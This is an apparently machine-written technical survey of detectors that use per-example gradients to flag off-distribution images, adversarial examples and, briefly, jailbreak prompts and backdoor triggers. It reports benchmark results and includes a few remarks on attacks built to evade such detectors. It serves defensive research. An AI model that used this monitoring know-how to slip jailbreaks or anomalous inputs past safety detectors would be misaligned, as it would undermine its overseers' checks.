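# Per-Example Gradients as Detectors of Anomalous and Adversarial Inputs

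## What a per-example gradient is and how a detector uses it

A per-example gradient is the derivative of a neural network's loss on one input with respect to the network's parameters. The parameters are the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the network turns an input into an output. The loss is a number that measures how badly that output fits a given answer. The gradient has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Training uses these derivatives to determine which way to adjust the parameters. Researchers have also used them after training to test for anomalous inputs, such as a photograph of something absent from the training data or a prompt designed to get forbidden help from a chatbot.

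Intuitively, a network should need little adjustment for an input it can already handle. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) treats the gradient as a measure of how much a trained network would have to change to represent an input properly. Most gradient detectors start from some version of this idea, but it needs a good deal of qualification. Computing a gradient is the easiest way to see why.

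### A gradient by hand

A hypothetical single-layer classifier sorts animals into cats and dogs using two measurements. It has four parameters, or weights, two for each class. The cat weights are 1 and 0.2, both dog weights are 0, and the input is (2, 1).

The forward pass computes the output from the input. The cat score is 1 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.2 and the dog score is 0. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, which gives 0.90 for cat and 0.10 for dog. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the labelled class. The loss is 0.11 if the label is "cat" and 2.3 if it is "dog".

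The backward pass uses the chain rule of calculus to work from the loss back to the weights. For this layer, each weight's entry in the gradient is the error of its class times the measurement that the weight multiplies. The error is the predicted probability minus the target (1 for the labelled class, 0 for the other). With the label "cat", the errors are −0.10 for cat and +0.10 for dog, so the gradient is −0.2 and −0.1 for the cat weights and +0.2 and +0.1 for the dog weights. The negative entries mean that raising the cat weights would lower the loss.

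A norm measures the size of such a list as a single number. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, which is 0.6 here. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squares, which is about 0.32 here. With the label "dog", the errors grow to 0.90 and −0.90, and the L1 norm rises to 5.4.

In a deep network, the last layer follows the same formula, with features from the earlier layers in place of the raw measurements, and the backward pass then continues through those layers. The L1 norm of the last layer's gradient is the L1 norm of the features times the L1 norm of the errors (3 × 0.2 in the example). Both factors are available after the forward pass, so a detector that uses only the last layer's gradient barely needs a backward pass.

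Training usually averages gradients over a batch, which can hide the unusual examples a detector is meant to find. Suppose a batch holds ten copies of the input above, nine labeled "cat" and one labeled "dog". The nine errors of −0.10 cancel the single error of 0.90 almost exactly. The batch gradient is therefore close to zero and the network's weights barely change, even though the "dog" example has a gradient norm of 5.4.

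Standard software returns only the total gradient, so recovering the separate ones takes extra work. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, observed that most frameworks of the time could do this only by running the backward pass once per example. The same report gives a shortcut for computing each gradient's norm, though not its direction. For an ordinary layer, the squared L2 norm is the sum of the squared errors times the sum of the squared inputs to the layer (0.02 × 5 = 0.1 in the example). A normal training step already computes these errors and inputs.

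### The missing label

Computing an example's loss requires a label, but inputs at deployment don't have one. A deployed spam filter or chatbot runs on "new, unlabeled data samples", as the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls them in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A detector therefore has to supply a stand-in label of its own.

A detector can use the model's predicted class as the label, or a uniform target that assigns every class the same probability. It can also draw labels at random from the model's predicted probabilities and average the resulting gradient norms, as *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) does in one of its scores. For language models, where the "label" is the text of a reply, the detector can fix the reply in advance. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) pairs every prompt with the single word "Sure"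 and computes the gradient that would make this compliant opening more likely.

These choices can give different results, as a second input to the toy classifier, (0, 3), shows. Its measurements have the same total as the first input's, but the model is much less certain about it, assigning 0.65 to cat and 0.35 to dog. The L1 norms are as follows.

| Stand-in label | Confident input (2, 1) | Uncertain input (0, 3) |
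|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Uniform target | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Drawn from the model's probabilities (average norm) | 1.1 | 2.7 |

With the predicted class as the label, an uncertain input has a larger gradient than one the model classifies confidently. With a uniform target, it has a smaller gradient, because a confident prediction needs more correction to make all classes equally likely. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, found the same reversal in a large image classifier. Normal images had larger gradients than out-of-distribution images under the uniform target, and smaller ones under the predicted class.

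Researchers have disagreed about which inputs should give larger gradients, even when they computed the same thing. Igoe and colleagues point out that Lee and AlRegib, in 2020, and Huang and colleagues, in their GradNorm detector, both measured a gradient against a uniform target but justified it with opposite predictions. Lee and AlRegib expected novel inputs to give larger gradients because the network would have to learn new features for them. Huang and colleagues expected normal inputs to give larger gradients, for the reason the toy example illustrates. Their argument assumes that the network is less certain about unfamiliar inputs. Neural networks often make confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and in those cases the ordering in the table can fail.

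Later work by Lee and colleagues uses another stand-in for the true label, one that marks every class as correct, with a separate yes-or-no loss for each class. In their test on a network trained only on handwritten digits, photographs and house numbers gave much larger gradients than digits. So a large gradient can indicate either an anomalous input or a normal one, depending on the label, and a reported norm is hard to interpret without knowing which label produced it.

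### Which gradient, and what to read from it

The gradients so far were taken with respect to the parameters, with the input held fixed. One can also hold the model fixed and differentiate the loss with respect to the input. For the first toy input with the label "cat", that gradient is (−0.10, −0.02), so lowering the first measurement is the quickest way to raise the loss. Attackers use this gradient to construct misleading images, and defenders have used it too. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, a detector that nudges each image in the direction that makes the model more confident and then examines the output. From here on, "gradient" means the parameter gradient unless the text says otherwise.

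A norm ignores the gradient's direction, which can matter more than its size. Directions are usually compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed, whatever their sizes. The gradients of the two toy inputs, both with the label "cat", have a cosine similarity of 0.45, so a training step on one would also reduce the loss on the other. Changing the second label to "dog" makes the similarity −0.45, so the stand-in label affects the gradient's direction as well as its size.

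A detector that uses a gradient's direction needs a reference gradient to compare it with. Xie and colleagues store the average gradient of a few unsafe prompts and flag new prompts whose gradients resemble it. *Medix* (2025), a method for finding off-distribution examples in a mixed collection, instead uses the average gradient of known normal data as its reference. It labels the collection's examples with their predicted classes and looks for those that shift the collection's typical gradient away from that average.

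Influence functions, which come from robust statistics, make a more careful comparison between two examples. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, pose the question as a counterfactual. If a training example *a* had counted for slightly more during training, how would the loss on another example *b* be different? The classical answer is

influence of *a* on *b* = −∇L(*b*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*a*)

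where ∇L(*a*) and ∇L(*b*) are the two per-example gradients and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Reading from the right, the gradient of *a* gives the push that this example exerts on the parameters. The inverse Hessian adjusts the push for the resistance of the other training data: a direction in which the average loss hardly curves is one where the parameters can move a long way without spoiling anything else, so a push in that direction has more effect. The gradient of *b* then converts the shift in parameters into a change in the loss on *b*. A negative result means that extra weight on *a* would have lowered the loss on *b*. Without the Hessian, the formula reduces to minus the plain product of the two gradients, which is −0.21 for the toy pair with both labels "cat".

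An influence function estimates how much the model's behaviour on one example depends on another through the parameters they share. The derivation assumes that training has reached the exact minimum of a strictly convex loss, a bowl-shaped surface with a single lowest point. Deep networks do not satisfy this, but logistic regression comes closer. When Koh and Liang removed single examples from the training data of a logistic regression on handwritten digits and retrained it, the actual changes in loss closely matched the predicted ones. Inverting the Hessian directly is infeasible for a large network, so practical versions approximate the inverse or avoid it.

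The formula also requires the training data and true labels. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) drops both requirements. It replaces the training data with a small trusted set, on which the model is known to behave normally, and the missing label with the predicted class. An input is then suspect if no trusted example helps explain the model's behaviour on it.

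### Five kinds of anomaly

"Anomalous" covers several problems that differ in who causes them and when a detector can act. The definitions of the four attacks below follow NIST.

| Target | What it is | Who causes it | When a detector can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-distribution input | An input of a kind the model did not meet in training | Usually nobody | At deployment |
| Adversarial example | An input with a slight, deliberate change that makes the model get it wrong | Someone who controls the input | At deployment |
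| Poisoned example | A training example that an attacker planted or altered | Someone who controls part of the training data | Before or during training |
| Backdoor trigger | An input feature that sets off hidden behaviour from training | Someone who controls both training data and later inputs | At deployment; the poisoned examples behind it, before training |
| Jailbreak prompt | A prompt that gets a language model to give help it should refuse | The user | At deployment, before the reply |

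An input can be off-distribution without an attacker. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a model for recognising skin lesions that receives a picture of a different skin condition, or of no lesion at all. The model will still classify the picture as one of the lesion types it was trained on.

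Poisoned examples avoid the labelling problem because training examples come with labels. A detector can therefore compute the actual training loss, although the attacker may have falsified the label. Backdoor attacks involve both training and inference. A company that trains its own model can screen the data, but one that downloads a finished model may never see the data and can only watch for the trigger.

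The categories overlap in practice. NIST describes jailbreaks that encode a request in an unusual format that the model can still interpret but its safety training did not cover. It also notes that poisoned data can plant a phrase that later works as a universal jailbreak. Still, there is no reason to expect one gradient test to detect all five, because a strange photograph may be unlike anything in the training data, while a jailbreak prompt can consist of ordinary sentences.

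### From a score to a decision

A norm, a cosine similarity or an influence estimate gives each input a score. The operator picks a threshold and flags every input whose score falls on the anomalous side of it. The false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs flagged at that threshold. Moving the threshold to flag fewer inputs reduces false alarms but increases misses.

Researchers use the AUROC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of anomalies caught against the false-positive rate, and it equals the chance that the detector ranks a random anomalous input as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

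Papers on off-distribution inputs also report FPR95. Liang and colleagues use "positive" to mean normal, so their FPR95 is the share of off-distribution inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal ones. It therefore measures misses. The false-alarm rate, which is the share of normal inputs flagged, is fixed at 5%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that other papers treat off-distribution inputs as the positive class, so two papers can report different quantities under the name FPR95.

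A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still perform poorly at any threshold an operator would want. The AUROC averages over all false-positive rates, including those of 40% or 70% that no service could tolerate, so it is a poor guide to performance in the narrow range that matters. On photographs from the nature collection iNaturalist, the detector of Huang and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.90, but its FPR95 was 50%, so half of the foreign images passed as normal. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) adapted the "Sure" test for jailbreaks to whole conversations and obtained an AUROC of 0.81 in their best setting. At a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless conversations, the test caught 51% of the attacks.

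The operator also has to choose a threshold before knowing what anomalies will turn up, and even a perfect AUROC guarantees only that some threshold separates the two groups in the test data. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN on a classifier of small photographs. When they set the threshold to flag 5% of normal images, the detector missed 4% of the foreign images from one collection, 11% from a second and 51% from a third. They then tuned the threshold on a separate set of foreign images that resembled the normal ones. The detector missed fewer foreign images but flagged almost 20% of normal ones, despite an AUROC of 0.99 on the first collection. Where attacks are rare, false alarms can outnumber real detections even at a much lower false-alarm rate.

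## Gradient norms and directions as tests for off-distribution images

An image classifier assigns every image to one of a fixed list of classes, even when the image shows something not on the list. Most detectors for such images use only the forward pass, which the classifier has to run anyway. A gradient-based detector is worth its extra complexity only if it outperforms these simpler detectors.

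### Scores that need no gradient

The maximum softmax probability, which is the probability a classifier assigns to its top class, is the oldest of the simple scores still in common use. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed it in 2016, on the assumption that this probability is lower for unfamiliar images. However, networks sometimes assign a very high probability to one class even when the image is unfamiliar, and the score then misses it.

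Later scores use information that the top probability leaves out. The Mahalanobis score (2018) measures how far an image's last hidden features, which the final layer uses to compute class scores, lie from the average features of the nearest class, allowing for the spread of the training data. The energy score (2020) is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the class scores. It keeps the overall level of the class scores, which softmax discards. Class scores of 10 and 5 give the same probabilities as 2 and −3, but the energy scores are 10.0 and 2.0. Under this sign convention, a high value counts as normal.

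These were the main rivals when Huang and colleagues introduced GradNorm in 2021.

### GradNorm as a product of two factors

GradNorm begins with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For C classes with predicted probabilities p₁ to p_C, the divergence between the uniform distribution and the prediction is

D = −(1/C) Σₖ log pₖ − log C

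D is zero when every class has the same probability and grows as the prediction concentrates on one class. Because log C is constant, D has the same gradient as the cross-entropy loss with a uniform label in place of the true one.

With that label, the error of class k is pₖ − 1/C, so the gradient's entry for the weight that connects the last hidden feature hᵢ to class k is hᵢ(pₖ − 1/C). GradNorm uses only the last layer and adds up the absolute values of its entries, which gives a product:

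GradNorm score = (Σᵢ |hᵢ|) × (Σₖ |1/C − pₖ|)

The first factor is the L1 norm of the features. The second measures how far the prediction is from uniform. Neither requires backpropagation.

The second factor is also closely related to an older score, the maximum softmax probability from 2016. If only the top class has a probability above 1/C, the sum simplifies to 2(p_max − 1/C), which ranks images in the same order as that score. This condition holds for most confident predictions with ten classes, but with a thousand, several classes often exceed 1/C and the two rankings differ more.

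The table shows three hypothetical inputs to a three-class classifier. The last two columns give the L1 norm of the last layer's gradient under two stand-in labels.

| Input | Prediction | Feature norm | Uniform label | Predicted class as label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 10 | 11.3 | 2.0 |
| Foreign image, uncertain prediction | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 6 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
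| Foreign image, confident and wrong | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 12 | 15.5 | 0.5 |

For the familiar image, the distances from 1/3 are 0.567, 0.283 and 0.283. Their sum is 1.133, which multiplied by the feature norm of 10 gives a score of 11.3. GradNorm treats low scores as anomalous, so a threshold of 5 would flag the uncertain foreign image. The confident foreign image would pass, with a higher score than the familiar image.

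When the label is the predicted class, the second factor becomes 2(1 − p_max) and the ordering reverses, as it did for the toy classifier. The detector now has to flag high scores, but the confident foreign image has the lowest score of the three, so the detector misses it again. Changing the label doesn't correct for overconfidence, because both versions of the score depend on the same probabilities.

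Another problem with the predicted-class version is that its two factors partly cancel for normal images. Huang and colleagues found that normal images tend to have larger features than foreign ones. Normal images also have large errors with the uniform label, but with the predicted class their errors are small, which partly offsets their large features. This fits the results on SUN, a collection of photographs of scenes, where the share of foreign images that passed as normal was 48 percentage points lower with the uniform label than with the predicted class.

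### The original results on ImageNet

The main test used a 101-layer residual network trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The foreign images came from iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (both scenes), and Textures, and shared no categories with ImageNet. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, GradNorm missed 54.70% of foreign images on average, compared with 71.03% for the energy score and 76.96% for the maximum softmax probability. Its AUROC was 0.863, against 0.827 for the energy score. GradNorm is a substantial improvement but still a weak safeguard, because it misses more than half of the foreign images.

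Two of the follow-up tests bear on why it worked. The first varied which parameters the gradient covered.

| Parameters used | Foreign images missed (FPR95) |
|---|---|
| First block of layers | 73.52% |
| Fourth and last block | 65.07% |
| All parameters | 69.35% |
| Final layer only | 54.70% |

Including gradients from the earlier layers made the detector considerably worse. This is hard to reconcile with the intuition that a gradient is useful because it measures how much the network would have to change, since those layers contain nearly all of the parameters.

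The second test used the two factors separately. The feature norm alone missed 71.00% of foreign images and the prediction factor alone missed 73.18%, while their product missed 54.70%. The benefit on ImageNet therefore came from combining two weak signals, both of which can be computed without a gradient.

The result also depends on the choice of norm. With the L2 norm instead of L1, the detector missed 76.83% of off-distribution images, which is worse than the energy score. Huang and colleagues compared the norms on the same four collections used for the headline result, so choosing L1 may make that result look somewhat better than it should. They also found that the detector did worse with larger networks. Tripling the width of the 101-layer network raised the share of missed images from 55.84% to 66.20%.

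### How much the gradient contributes

Igoe and colleagues argued in 2022 that GradNorm's success has little to do with gradients. For the last-layer version, part of this follows from algebra, since the score depends only on the features and the probabilities. Experiments can settle whether the score combines them well and whether gradients from deeper in the network add anything.

Their first experiment used three small collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle (CIFAR-10). Each served in turn as the normal data, with the other two as foreign data, which gives six pairs. The mean AUROC was 0.935 for the prediction factor alone, 0.906 for last-layer GradNorm and 0.892 for GradNorm over all parameters.

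They also tested their own gradient score, ExGrad, which draws its labels from the model's predicted probabilities. At the last layer, it is also a product, 2 × (feature norm) × Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ). ExGrad's AUROC was 0.925, while the factor Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) alone reached 0.933. In both cases, the simplest score, which uses neither gradients nor features, did best.

However, the margins are small compared with the variation between pairs. The standard deviation across the six pairs was 0.064 for the prediction factor and 0.092 for last-layer GradNorm. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the foreign data, GradNorm scored clearly higher, at 0.995 against 0.948 for the prediction factor.

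On ImageNet, the prediction factor alone scored only 0.816, against 0.864 for GradNorm, so one can't simply discard the features. But Igoe and colleagues also multiplied the feature norm by the energy score, which again needs no gradient. This scored 0.879 and beat GradNorm on all four off-distribution datasets. I think this is the strongest evidence for their position, because it holds on the benchmark that established GradNorm's reputation.

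ExGrad fell to 0.694 on the same test. Its two factors have opposing effects, as they do when the predicted class is used as the label. This may explain part of the drop, though Igoe and colleagues consider the cause unclear.

Igoe and colleagues' second experiment addressed Lee and AlRegib's idea that large gradients reveal missing features. Igoe and colleagues objected that a network can lower the loss on a single image with a uniform label by flattening its prediction for that image, without learning new features. Their BatchGrad score therefore adds one training image from each class to the loss, so that lowering it requires a classifier that still works. If gradients did reveal missing features, the all-layer version should have done better than the last-layer version, but its AUROC was much lower, at 0.787 against 0.925.

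This is evidence against the missing-features explanation, but it is not decisive. A gradient describes only the first small step of learning, so it may be a poor guide to how hard the whole task would be. Every gradient score in the experiments is also a norm, so they leave open whether the direction of a gradient, especially a gradient over the whole network, holds information that the features and outputs lack. Igoe and colleagues allow for this possibility.

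### Why the CIFAR-10 result did not carry over

Huang and colleagues also tested GradNorm with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and reported a mean AUROC of 0.931. GradNorm did much worse in a later benchmark, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which ran about 40 detection methods under common conditions. The benchmark divided the foreign images into "near" collections, which are hard to tell from the normal data, and "far" ones, which are easier. On CIFAR-10, GradNorm's AUROC was 0.549 for near images and 0.576 for far ones, barely better than guessing. The maximum softmax probability reached 0.880 and 0.907 on the same classifiers.

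Differences in the test images can't explain the gap. Three of the four far collections (house numbers, textures and scenes) were also in the original test, where GradNorm's AUROCs were 0.967, 0.908 and 0.852. If GradNorm had repeated those results, its average over the four collections would have been at least 0.68, even with an AUROC of 0 on the fourth. Chance variation in training is also an unlikely cause, because the benchmark averaged three training runs that differed little.

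The classifier is a more likely reason. Huang and colleagues used a ResNet-20, while OpenOOD used a ResNet-18, which is much larger despite the lower number, and trained it on a different schedule. Huang and colleagues also found that GradNorm does worse on larger ImageNet networks, which supports this explanation. GradNorm did well on other CIFAR-10 classifiers. In *GradOrth*, Behpour, Doan and colleagues (2023) tested it on a DenseNet, where it reached 0.930 over six foreign collections, and Igoe and colleagues got good results with a third network. A difference in implementation is also a possible reason.

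The product formula suggests why changing the classifier could hurt GradNorm so much. With ten classes, GradNorm's prediction factor ranks images mostly as the maximum softmax probability does, and that score worked well on OpenOOD's classifiers, so the feature norm must have spoiled the ranking. This can easily happen when a classifier is confident about nearly every image. If a normal image has a top probability of 0.999 and an off-distribution image has one of 0.90, their prediction factors are 1.80 and 1.60. The off-distribution image then scores higher if its feature norm is just 13% larger. Measuring the two factors separately on the ResNet-18 would test this explanation.

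On ImageNet-1K, the original finding held up better. With a ResNet-50, GradNorm's AUROC for far images was 0.903, slightly ahead of the energy score (0.895) and well ahead of the maximum softmax probability (0.852). For near images it was 0.730, behind both, but the original test had no collections as hard as these. Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet collections into near and far by how difficult detectors found them, which partly explains the gap between GradNorm's two results.

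GradNorm failed more completely on transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. In *GROOD*, ElAraby, Sahoo and colleagues (2023) tested it on two ImageNet transformers and found AUROCs of 0.418 and 0.355 for far off-distribution images. Values below 0.5 mean that GradNorm tended to rank these images as more normal than in-distribution ones. The use of gradients may not be the cause, because ASH, which prunes the network's activations and uses no gradient, also fell to 0.516 and 0.446. An operator would still need to test GradNorm on the particular classifier before relying on it.

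### Projecting the gradient onto normal directions

A gradient's norm can miss an anomaly that its direction would reveal. Suppose a network has two features, and normal images almost always activate the first much more than the second. One image has features (10, 1) and another has (1, 10). Both feature vectors have an L1 norm of 11, so if the network makes the same prediction for both images, GradNorm gives them the same score, even though the second is unusual.

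GradOrth, a method from Behpour and colleagues, is designed to catch such cases. It first runs a small sample of normal images through the network, ten per class for ImageNet, and collects their last hidden features. It then uses singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, to select the smallest set of directions that captures 97% of the features' total squared size. For a new image, GradOrth projects the last layer's gradient onto those directions and takes the L2 norm of the result. A small norm indicates an anomaly. In the example, if the first feature is the only normal direction and the errors are equal, the image with features (10, 1) would score ten times as high as the other.

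On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, GradOrth missed 18.57% of off-distribution images, compared with 22.73% for the best version of ASH and 40.29% for GradNorm. On CIFAR-10, GradOrth missed 12.34% and ASH missed 15.05%. These results are strong, but the ImageNet test used the same four image collections as the original GradNorm test, so it gives little evidence about images that resemble the training data.

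They also do not refute Igoe and colleagues. The last layer's gradient is still an error multiplied by a feature vector, and the projection affects only the features. The score is therefore the size of the error times the length of the feature vector's component in the normal directions, and a forward pass is enough to compute both. GradOrth shows that the direction of the features is informative, but the Mahalanobis score had already used that information in another form. When Behpour and colleagues extended the method to the gradients of all layers, the share of foreign images it missed on ImageNet rose slightly, to 20.35%.

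### Using the gradient of the whole network

A better test of the critique would compare the full gradient, including its direction, with features under the same scoring rule. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) come closest to this in *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

The main obstacle is the size of the gradient. A ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million parameters, so each image's gradient is a list of that many numbers, and distances between such long lists are unreliable. The method shortens the list in four steps.

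1. It differentiates the energy score, which needs no label. The result is an average of the gradients of the class scores, weighted by the predicted probabilities.
2. It usually standardises each entry, using the mean and variance of that entry over the training data.
3. It projects the gradient onto a few hundred or a thousand directions. These are either the principal components of the training gradients, meaning the directions in which they vary most, or the average gradient of each class, which is cheaper to compute.
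4. It passes the shortened gradient to an existing detection score in place of the features.

Gradient directions distinguish normal from off-distribution images. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues projected gradients onto 200 principal components and measured the share of each gradient's length that lay outside them. This share was 8% for normal test images and 87% for images of house numbers.

They then ran six detection scores on both the features and the shortened gradients. The table gives the best feature result and the best gradient result on four ImageNet networks. Two of the scores in the table, ReAct and BATS, limit extreme values before computing an energy score.

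| Network | Best score on features: images missed | Best score on gradients: images missed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.70% (ReAct) | 23.03% (ReAct) |
| MobileNet-v2 | 50.11% (ReAct) | 43.16% (BATS) |
| DenseNet-121 | 43.47% (ReAct) | 37.96% (BATS) |
| Vision transformer | 29.17% (energy) | 23.75% (ReAct) |

Gradients gave a lower average miss rate than features on every network, by five to eight percentage points, but the ResNet-50 result is doubtful because its average includes a miss rate of exactly 0.00% on the Places collection. The same method missed 45% of the scenes in SUN, and between 37% and 57% of Places on the other three networks. Wu and colleagues take the perfect score as a sign that Places differs sharply from ImageNet in gradient space. An artefact of how the images were prepared seems at least as likely, since the other networks show no similar result. Without Places,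 the average miss rate on ResNet-50 is 29.8% for features and 30.7% for gradients, so the advantage disappears.

The gains on the other three networks do not depend on any such outlier, but they are still hard to attribute to the gradients themselves. The winning gradient scores use an extra linear classifier that Wu and colleagues trained on the gradients of 50,000 images, while the feature scores use the network's original final layer. The gradient also covers every layer, whereas the feature scores use only the last hidden features. Because the gradient at each ordinary layer is computed from that layer's inputs as well as the error passed back to it, the improvement could come from the activations of earlier layers, which are available from a forward pass alone. A fairer comparison would give both detectors the same layers and the same additional training.

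This is some evidence that full gradients contain useful information beyond the last layer's features and outputs. It narrows the critique, which was strongest for gradient norms, but doesn't establish that a detector needs a backward pass to get that information.

This approach takes much more time and memory than last-layer methods. Wu and colleagues measured 748 milliseconds per image for a ResNet-50 on their hardware, of which the backward pass took 747. Finding the principal components for a CIFAR-10 classifier took 14 hours, compared with about 20 seconds for the class averages. For ImageNet, storing a thousand average gradients means storing about 26 billion numbers.

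### A gradient with respect to an artificial prototype

GROOD, which ElAraby and colleagues first posted in 2023 and published in September 2025, takes gradients with respect to something other than the network's parameters. A well-trained network tends to gather the features of each class into a tight cluster, and GROOD uses the average of each cluster as that class's prototype.

GROOD adds one more prototype to represent foreign images, without needing any real ones. It mixes the early-layer activations of normal images in equal parts with those typical of the second most likely class, and passes the mixtures through the rest of the network. It then discards the resulting features that are too close to a class prototype and averages the rest to form the new prototype.

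For a new image, GROOD measures the distance from its features to every prototype and converts the distances into probabilities with a softmax, so that nearer prototypes get higher probabilities. It then asks how the loss for a known class would change if the foreign prototype moved. The gradient has a simple form:

gradient = p_foreign × (unit vector from the foreign prototype to the image's features)

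The gradient's length is the probability of the foreign prototype, and its direction shows on which side of that prototype the image lies. With two classes, an image at distances 1 and 5 from the class prototypes and 4 from the foreign one has a gradient of length 0.05. If the distances are instead 4 and 5 from the class prototypes and 3 from the foreign one, the length is 0.67. The final score is the distance from the new image's gradient to the nearest gradient among the training images, so it depends on both length and direction.

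The gradient-based method of ElAraby and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.912 for near off-distribution images on CIFAR-10, against 0.906 for a nearest-neighbour search on ordinary features, which uses no gradient. On ImageNet-1K the advantage was larger, 0.789 against 0.711. ElAraby and colleagues argue that the gradient is essential because the plain distance to a noise-based prototype reached only 0.799 on CIFAR-10. That comparison is weak because the full method also looks up the nearest training example.

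GROOD's formula contains only features, prototypes and distances, so it is in effect an activation-based detector, which uses the network's internal activations from a forward pass and needs no backward pass. The gradient was used to derive a useful formula, much as it was for GradNorm. GROOD therefore supports Igoe and colleagues' argument more than it rebuts it.

Another experiment by ElAraby and colleagues suggests that knowing what anomalies look like matters more than the form of the score. When they used 100 images from the collection they were about to test to build the foreign prototype, the AUROC for near images on ImageNet-1K rose from 0.789 to 0.910. An operator will rarely have such images in advance.

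### Where detection methods stood by late 2025

The next table gives AUROCs on the OpenOOD benchmark for the older scores and more recent ones. The figures for GROOD and NCI (a 2025 method) come from ElAraby and colleagues, and the rest come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (2016) | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
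| Energy score (2020) | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| GradNorm (2021) | 0.549 | 0.576 | 0.730 | 0.903 |
| ReAct (2021) | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| Nearest neighbours (2022) | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH (2022) | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| NCI (2025) | 0.888 | 0.913 | 0.786 | 0.955 |
| GROOD (2025 version) | 0.912 | 0.938 | 0.789 | 0.948 |

No method is best on every benchmark. ASH is the best of these on far images for ImageNet and among the worst on CIFAR-10. Progress on near images has been slow, and on ImageNet-1K the best AUROC in the table is only 0.03 above that of the 2016 baseline. ElAraby and colleagues also quote AUROCs of 0.952 on near images and 0.902 on far ones for CombOOD, a 2024 method. The near-image figure would be a very large advance, but it is unusual for a detector to do better on near images, which are harder, so the numbers need checking.

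All the methods in the table work on an already trained classifier. Methods that change the training can do better but require retraining the classifier. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) uses the order in which a classifier ranks all its classes. When the top class is "cat", for instance, "dog" may usually come second and "truck" near the bottom. A foreign image can get the same top class by accident but is less likely to reproduce the rest of the order. The method works out a typical order for each class, trains a classifier to follow it, and flags images that depart from it. Compared with 34 other methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet, it came second on average for near images and third for far ones. It uses no per-example gradients at detection time.

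Denipitiyage and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure, a method from 2018, still did better on near images. It trains the classifier to assign equal probability to every class when shown images from an additional, foreign set. In OpenOOD's tests on CIFAR-10, it reached an AUROC of 0.948 for near images, compared with 0.912 for GROOD, but it needs a suitable set of foreign images for training.

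## Gradient tests for adversarially perturbed images

An adversarial image is harder to recognise as unusual than an out-of-distribution one, because the attacker starts from a normal image and changes it very little. However, a successful attack makes the classifier give a wrong answer, and a gradient computed from that answer may reveal the mistake. The main detectors built on this idea date from 2020 to 2023 and were tested on small image classifiers, mostly against attackers who did not know about the detector.

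Most of the attacks in these tests use the gradient with respect to the input. FGSM takes one step, changing every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. BIM and PGD take many smaller steps of the same kind. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) search for the smallest change that alters the predicted class.

### Why an attack might show up in the gradient

A classifier's decision boundary is where two classes tie for the highest probability. An attack that changes the image as little as possible stops just past this boundary, where the wrong class is only slightly more probable than the next class. As with uncertain off-distribution images, the gradient is therefore large when the predicted class is used as the stand-in label. For a feature norm of 10, the last-layer gradient norm is 1.0 for a normal image with a top probability of 0.95 and 9.0 for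 an adversarial image with a top probability of 0.55.

A high-confidence attack avoids this by continuing past the boundary. At a top probability of 0.999, the norm drops to 0.02, well below that of the normal image. Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018), in *Gradient Similarity*, observed both effects on a classifier for two of the CIFAR-10 classes. With DeepFool, every adversarial image had a larger gradient than its original. The share was 93% for a version of BIM that stopped as soon as the class changed, 2% for a version that always completed its ten steps, and 21% for FGSM. The FGSM result was probably low because its single step moved the images about five times as far as DeepFool did.

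A simple threshold on gradient size can therefore work well against attacks that stop at the decision boundary. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) describes a test that rejects an image if the gradient of the model's output with respect to the input is too large. On CIFAR-10, the test flagged 6% of clean images and caught 96% of PGD images and all C&W images, but only 22% of images from an attack designed to evade it. All three attacks changed each image only until the classifier got it wrong.

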